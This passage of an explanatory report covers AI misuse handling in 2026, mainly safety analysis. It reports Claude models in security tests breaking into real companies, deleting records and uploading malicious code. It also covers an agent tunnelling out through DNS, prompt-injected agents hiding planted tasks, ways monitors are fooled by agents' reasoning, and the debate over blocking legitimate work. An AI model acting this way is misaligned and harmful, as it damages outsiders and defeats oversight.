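A banned user can also move to a competitor, and some campaigns use several companies' models from the start. OpenAI publishes its findings partly to help other companies spot these campaigns.

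The most established kind of sharing uses a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Companies compare uploads with the list and report matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. About 84% of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the centre in the first half of 2026 came from such matches. This works because the same files keep circulating and are almost always illegal to possess. Prompts sent to an agent have neither property, because an attacker can reword them and a security tester may send the same ones for legitimate reasons.

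Providers can more easily share methods of attack. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic regularly gives partners in government and industry technical indicators, descriptions of attackers' techniques and findings from its investigations. The address of a server that controls malware and the hash of a malicious file are useful indicators because they point to an attack without exposing an ordinary customer's work.

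After the Amazon episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would help a company that receives a warning decide how quickly to act. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give it threat reports before publication.

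OpenAI (2025) lists among its collaborators the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, which works on child safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, cites the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme as evidence that catching online predators takes cooperation between many organisations. Lantern lets companies exchange signals about accounts that break child-safety rules. Companies in an equivalent programme for agent misuse would agree much less about what counts as a violation.

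Sharing details of suspected customers is harder. Email addresses, payment details and prompts are often personal data, so privacy laws and the provider's own contracts may restrict who can receive them. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers could also face questions under competition law. A provider that tells a rival which accounts it suspects may reveal who its customers are or how its detectors work.

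A shared blacklist would also spread mistakes. A wrongly banned business can currently move its agents to another provider while it appeals, but if every provider copied the ban, it would have no provider to move to. A provider that receives a warning should therefore investigate and make its own decision. It also needs to be told if the first provider reverses the ban, so that it doesn't keep acting on the mistake after a successful appeal.

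### The dispute over blocking harmless work

Critics of heavy blocking argue that it certainly hinders legitimate users, while its benefits are hard to see. An average can make that burden look small. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but biologists and security workers, who develop treatments and repair software, had a far larger share of their work rerouted. A blocked attacker can often use an older model, an open model or a search engine instead. Some people who worry about AI also think misuse by ordinary API customers is a small part of the total danger, which makes heavy blocking harder to justify.

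The case for friction depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Under the cost rule for thresholds, even a tiny chance of helping someone make a biological weapon can justify many wrongful blocks. Anthropic also argues that its safety margin helps against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the classifier. If the classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, such a jailbreak may still reach something dangerous. With the margin in place, the same jailbreak gets only harmless help. In June, Anthropic believed that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had stayed within the margin or reached only ambiguous requests beyond it.

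The two sides disagree partly about what a blocked request would have given an attacker. Outside experts could test this by checking how many of a random sample of blocked requests would have produced something that freely available tools couldn't. Without such a test, a provider doesn't know how many attacks it has prevented, even though it can count the people it has frustrated.

Amazon's bypass gives both sides some support. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier probably prevented little direct harm, since much weaker models could do the same work. But the bypass had also led the government to impose the export controls that made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks, which hurt honest customers much more than some extra false alarms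 did.

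## Harmful agents on honest accounts

Bans, identity checks and police referrals are designed for customers who mean harm. They don't fit cases where a customer makes a reasonable request and the agent then does something destructive. The best-documented cases from 2026 come from AI companies' own tests and internal use, where the companies keep full records. Evidence about customers' agents is more indirect.

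### Three kinds of misbehaviour

An agent can exceed its instructions by choosing a harmful way to reach the user's goal. For example, a user might ask it to free up disk space, and the agent might delete a database that the company still needs.

An agent can also follow instructions that an outsider planted in a web page or email, an attack known as prompt injection. A common version presents the planted task as a message from the user. The user may not notice the attack, because the agent can still do what they asked. Pramod and colleagues had an agent obey planted instructions in 1,881 transcripts, and in 938 of them it also finished the user's task. The researchers told the model not to mention the planted task afterwards, so anyone who read only its final message would have thought it had simply done the user's task well.

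Finally, the model itself may have a lasting harmful tendency, which it carries into every customer's sessions. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a tendency to act against the wishes of developers and users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on the context. The context-dependent kind might never appear in most customers' work but show up often in one unusual type of job.

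These causes can overlap, since planted instructions work only on a model that tends to obey them. A provider still needs to know the main cause to choose the remedy, which may be a clearer limit on the task, the removal of a web page or a change to the model.

### Four break-ins during security tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI had reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

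The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a secret on a fictional target's computer, and nobody involved wanted to attack a real company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it because the company had the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

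Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the code, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database.

None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, so unclear instructions were part of the problem. But Anthropic also identified two faults in the models. They were reckless, continuing with a task even when that could cause harm, and their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

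Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for most customers, but members of the verified-access programmes do ask for attacks and have looser safeguards, so their work is closer to the test conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions there, but in that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

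### Replaying a session

An AI provider that has kept a session's transcript can restart the model from any point in it, change one thing and see whether the model still causes harm. Facebook couldn't rerun a spammer's actions this way to find out why the spam went out.

If the harm stops when the provider deletes a suspicious email from the transcript, the email probably caused it. If it stops when the provider states the user's limits more clearly, the original instructions were probably too vague. If neither change helps, but a different model behaves well in the same situation, the first model is probably the cause.

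Anthropic reran parts of its incidents this way. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it continued the attack in most reruns. A provider that looked only at the original session would have overestimated this model's safety.

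The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The task was the same, so the difference comes from the models. The 30% rate may not apply to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

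An agent's explanation of why it acted is less reliable evidence than a rerun. Anthropic's first report said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic based this on the models' reasoning, where they repeatedly wrote that the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

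A rerun may not reveal that a customer is lying. An attacker could plant instructions on their own website, send their agent to read them and then pose as the victim. The rerun would show that the page caused the harm but not who wrote it. The provider could give the customer the benefit of the doubt once, but it should become suspicious if the page keeps affecting that account and no others.

### Why judging the account doesn't help

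An agent is no less likely to misbehave for a customer who has shown a passport and paid their bills for two years. But the customer's record can still help a provider judge whether a flagged session is more likely to involve misuse by the customer or misbehaviour by the agent. Suppose that agents misbehave in 1 in 10,000 sessions, whoever the customer is, and that customers misuse them in 1 in 1,000 sessions on new accounts and 1 in 100,000 on established ones. (These rates are invented.) If a monitor catches both problems equally well, a correctly flagged session on a new account is ten times as likely to be misuse as misbehaviour. On an established account, misbehaviour is ten times as likely as misuse. A customer's good history is therefore a reason to examine the agent rather than dismiss the flag.

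Banning the account leaves the same model running for everyone else. Suppose a fault in a model causes serious damage in one session in a million, and customers run 10 million sessions a day. About ten customers will suffer damage each day, even if the provider bans every affected account. A customer who runs 100 sessions a day would encounter the fault about once in 27 years, so individual accounts rarely show a pattern, and only someone who can see all the traffic is likely to notice one.

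Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same real company in all four separate runs of one test. The shared name would probably not have misled all four testers if they had been human. A fault can therefore reach many customers on the day a new model comes out, or when someone plants instructions on a popular website.

When many sessions involve the same fault and look alike, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest, so monitoring that relies on repeated chances to catch the fault is less effective.

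A provider can look for model faults by comparing versions on similar work. Suppose the old version causes damage in 10 sessions per million and the new one in 30 per million. Over a million sessions each, a count of confirmed cases would reveal the increase, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. A count of unreviewed flags would not reveal it if the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions. Each version would then produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the two totals would typically differ by about 45 by chance, which is more than enough to hide 20 extra true flags.

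### Searching from one confirmed case

Once a provider has confirmed one case, it knows what to look for elsewhere. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a group of transcripts from other tests in which Claude turned out to have had access. Staff discovered this group, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting records for METR, the evaluation group.

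Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run left one transcript, that is about one in 69 million transcripts, far too rare to find by random sampling. The first search had failed because it covered the wrong set of records. A provider that suspects a shared fault should therefore search widely, even if it thinks most of its traffic is unaffected. The wider search could still have missed incidents if Claude, as the reviewer, made the same errors of judgement as the models it was checking.

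Searching customers' sessions this way would be harder. The January incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. Under Anthropic's usual 30-day limit for unflagged API content, a similar session on a customer's account would already have been deleted. Anthropic could look for the fault in new traffic but couldn't find or warn most of the customers already affected.

Investigators also need different links here from the ones that expose a network of fake accounts. A shared payment card doesn't help identify a fault in the model, but a shared model version, tool or web page might. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, for example, the same company had built the tests. When an attacker plants instructions in a web page, the page can be a strong link, because agents from unrelated accounts may all read the same text. The attacker can weaken this link by showing each visitor different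 text.

### The compromised-account comparison

The nearest precedent on a social network is the compromised account, which Facebook returned to its owner. During one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues describe, returning accounts also reduced the number of malicious messages, because the attackers could no longer send from them.

An AI provider could treat an honest customer in much the same way. It would stop the harmful session, tell the customer what the agent had done and help them reset any passwords it had exposed. It would then restore access without recording a violation. It should also warn outsiders whose systems the agent damaged, as Anthropic did after its incidents.

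Malware resembles a harmful agent on an honest account more closely than a stolen password does. It runs on the owner's computer and acts through the owner's login, usually without their knowledge. When Facebook sent a CAPTCHA to a computer infected with the Koobface malware, some versions showed the puzzle to the owner and warned that the computer would shut down unless they solved it. Many people did, and Koobface sent their answers back to Facebook, so it passed the CAPTCHAs about as often as a human would.

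An agent under an attacker's influence could similarly deceive its owner by describing a dangerous action as routine maintenance and asking for approval. A provider that wants the owner's decision should therefore ask for it through a channel the agent can't control, such as a notice on the account page. The notice should show the proposed action, such as "delete 4,000 customer records", not just the agent's reason for it.

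Returning an account to its owner solves less if the cause of the abuse remains. After Facebook locked a phisher out, the stolen password stopped working. But if a web page with planted instructions stays online, the customer's agent may read it again in the next session, so the provider needs to block the page or warn its users about it.

If the model is at fault, the provider supplied the faulty part, and any lasting fix has to change the model or what it can do. The provider could block one dangerous type of action for all customers, switch them to another version or retrain the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety after the incidents.

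Withdrawing a model protects everyone from the fault but interrupts a lot of harmless work. Fable 5's suspension in June had a different cause, but it showed how disruptive a withdrawal can be. For a fault that affects one session in a million, it usually makes sense to block the dangerous action first, unless the damage could be catastrophic or the provider doesn't know which action to block.

### How providers watch coding agents

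OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rarely raised alerts, but a later case shows how quickly the company can respond to one. An agent had used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, linked in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that.

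Detection was therefore fast, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. A review that takes hours could still limit the damage from a long job, such as the runs in Anthropic's incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. But an agent that obeys a planted instruction may need only two messages to do the harm, which is too fast for such a review to prevent.

Anthropic's risk report distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that stop an action before it takes effect. These measures include isolated environments, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that block actions. After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether several monitors would have caught them.

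| Monitor | When it works | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Before the action | Caught the behaviour "reliably" |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Before the action | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Auto mode's classifiers | Before the action | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | Afterwards | Missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

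These results are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran the tests, and three or four incidents are too few to estimate recall. Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, which was the assigned task, so they might have blocked the exercise even if Claude had attacked only the fictional target. Their success therefore doesn't show that they can recognise an agent exceeding its instructions.

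In the case the monitor missed, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that the agent was doing no real harm. Reasoning text often helps a monitor, but here it led the monitor to repeat the agent's mistake. A monitor that judged the actions without the agent's explanation might have done better, since separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the systems as real when they saw the tool outputs without the earlier context.

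Neither OpenAI's alert count nor Anthropic's table gives the share of flags that are correct. The evidence shows that monitors can catch serious misbehaviour, but not how much innocent work they would interrupt on customers' accounts.

Coverage matters as well as accuracy, because even an accurate monitor can't help with agents that aren't connected to it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the lapses in Anthropic's report.

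Anthropic also seems less sure of its protections for customers' agents than for its own. It argues in its report that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through internal use. But it calls mitigation of such harm only "somewhat likely" in customers' use, compared with "likely" for most reversible threats from internal use. This would make sense if a company can see and control more of what its own agents do.

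### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have begun to check these systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR found several new vulnerabilities while stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

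METR also examined Anthropic's case that its models' misalignment posed little danger. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August because of the security incidents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess on 20 October that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low.

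The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The risk will therefore grow as models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

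They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic included in its internal report but withheld from the public version. Customers and other outsiders have reason to be cautious about a provider's published successes, because the failures that would put them in context may be confidential.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR judged the company's evidence and did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter METR's conclusions.

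The problem may also be getting harder. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

METR will have much better access for its separate investigation of the four break-ins. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That should let METR check Anthropic's explanation of the incidents against the original records.
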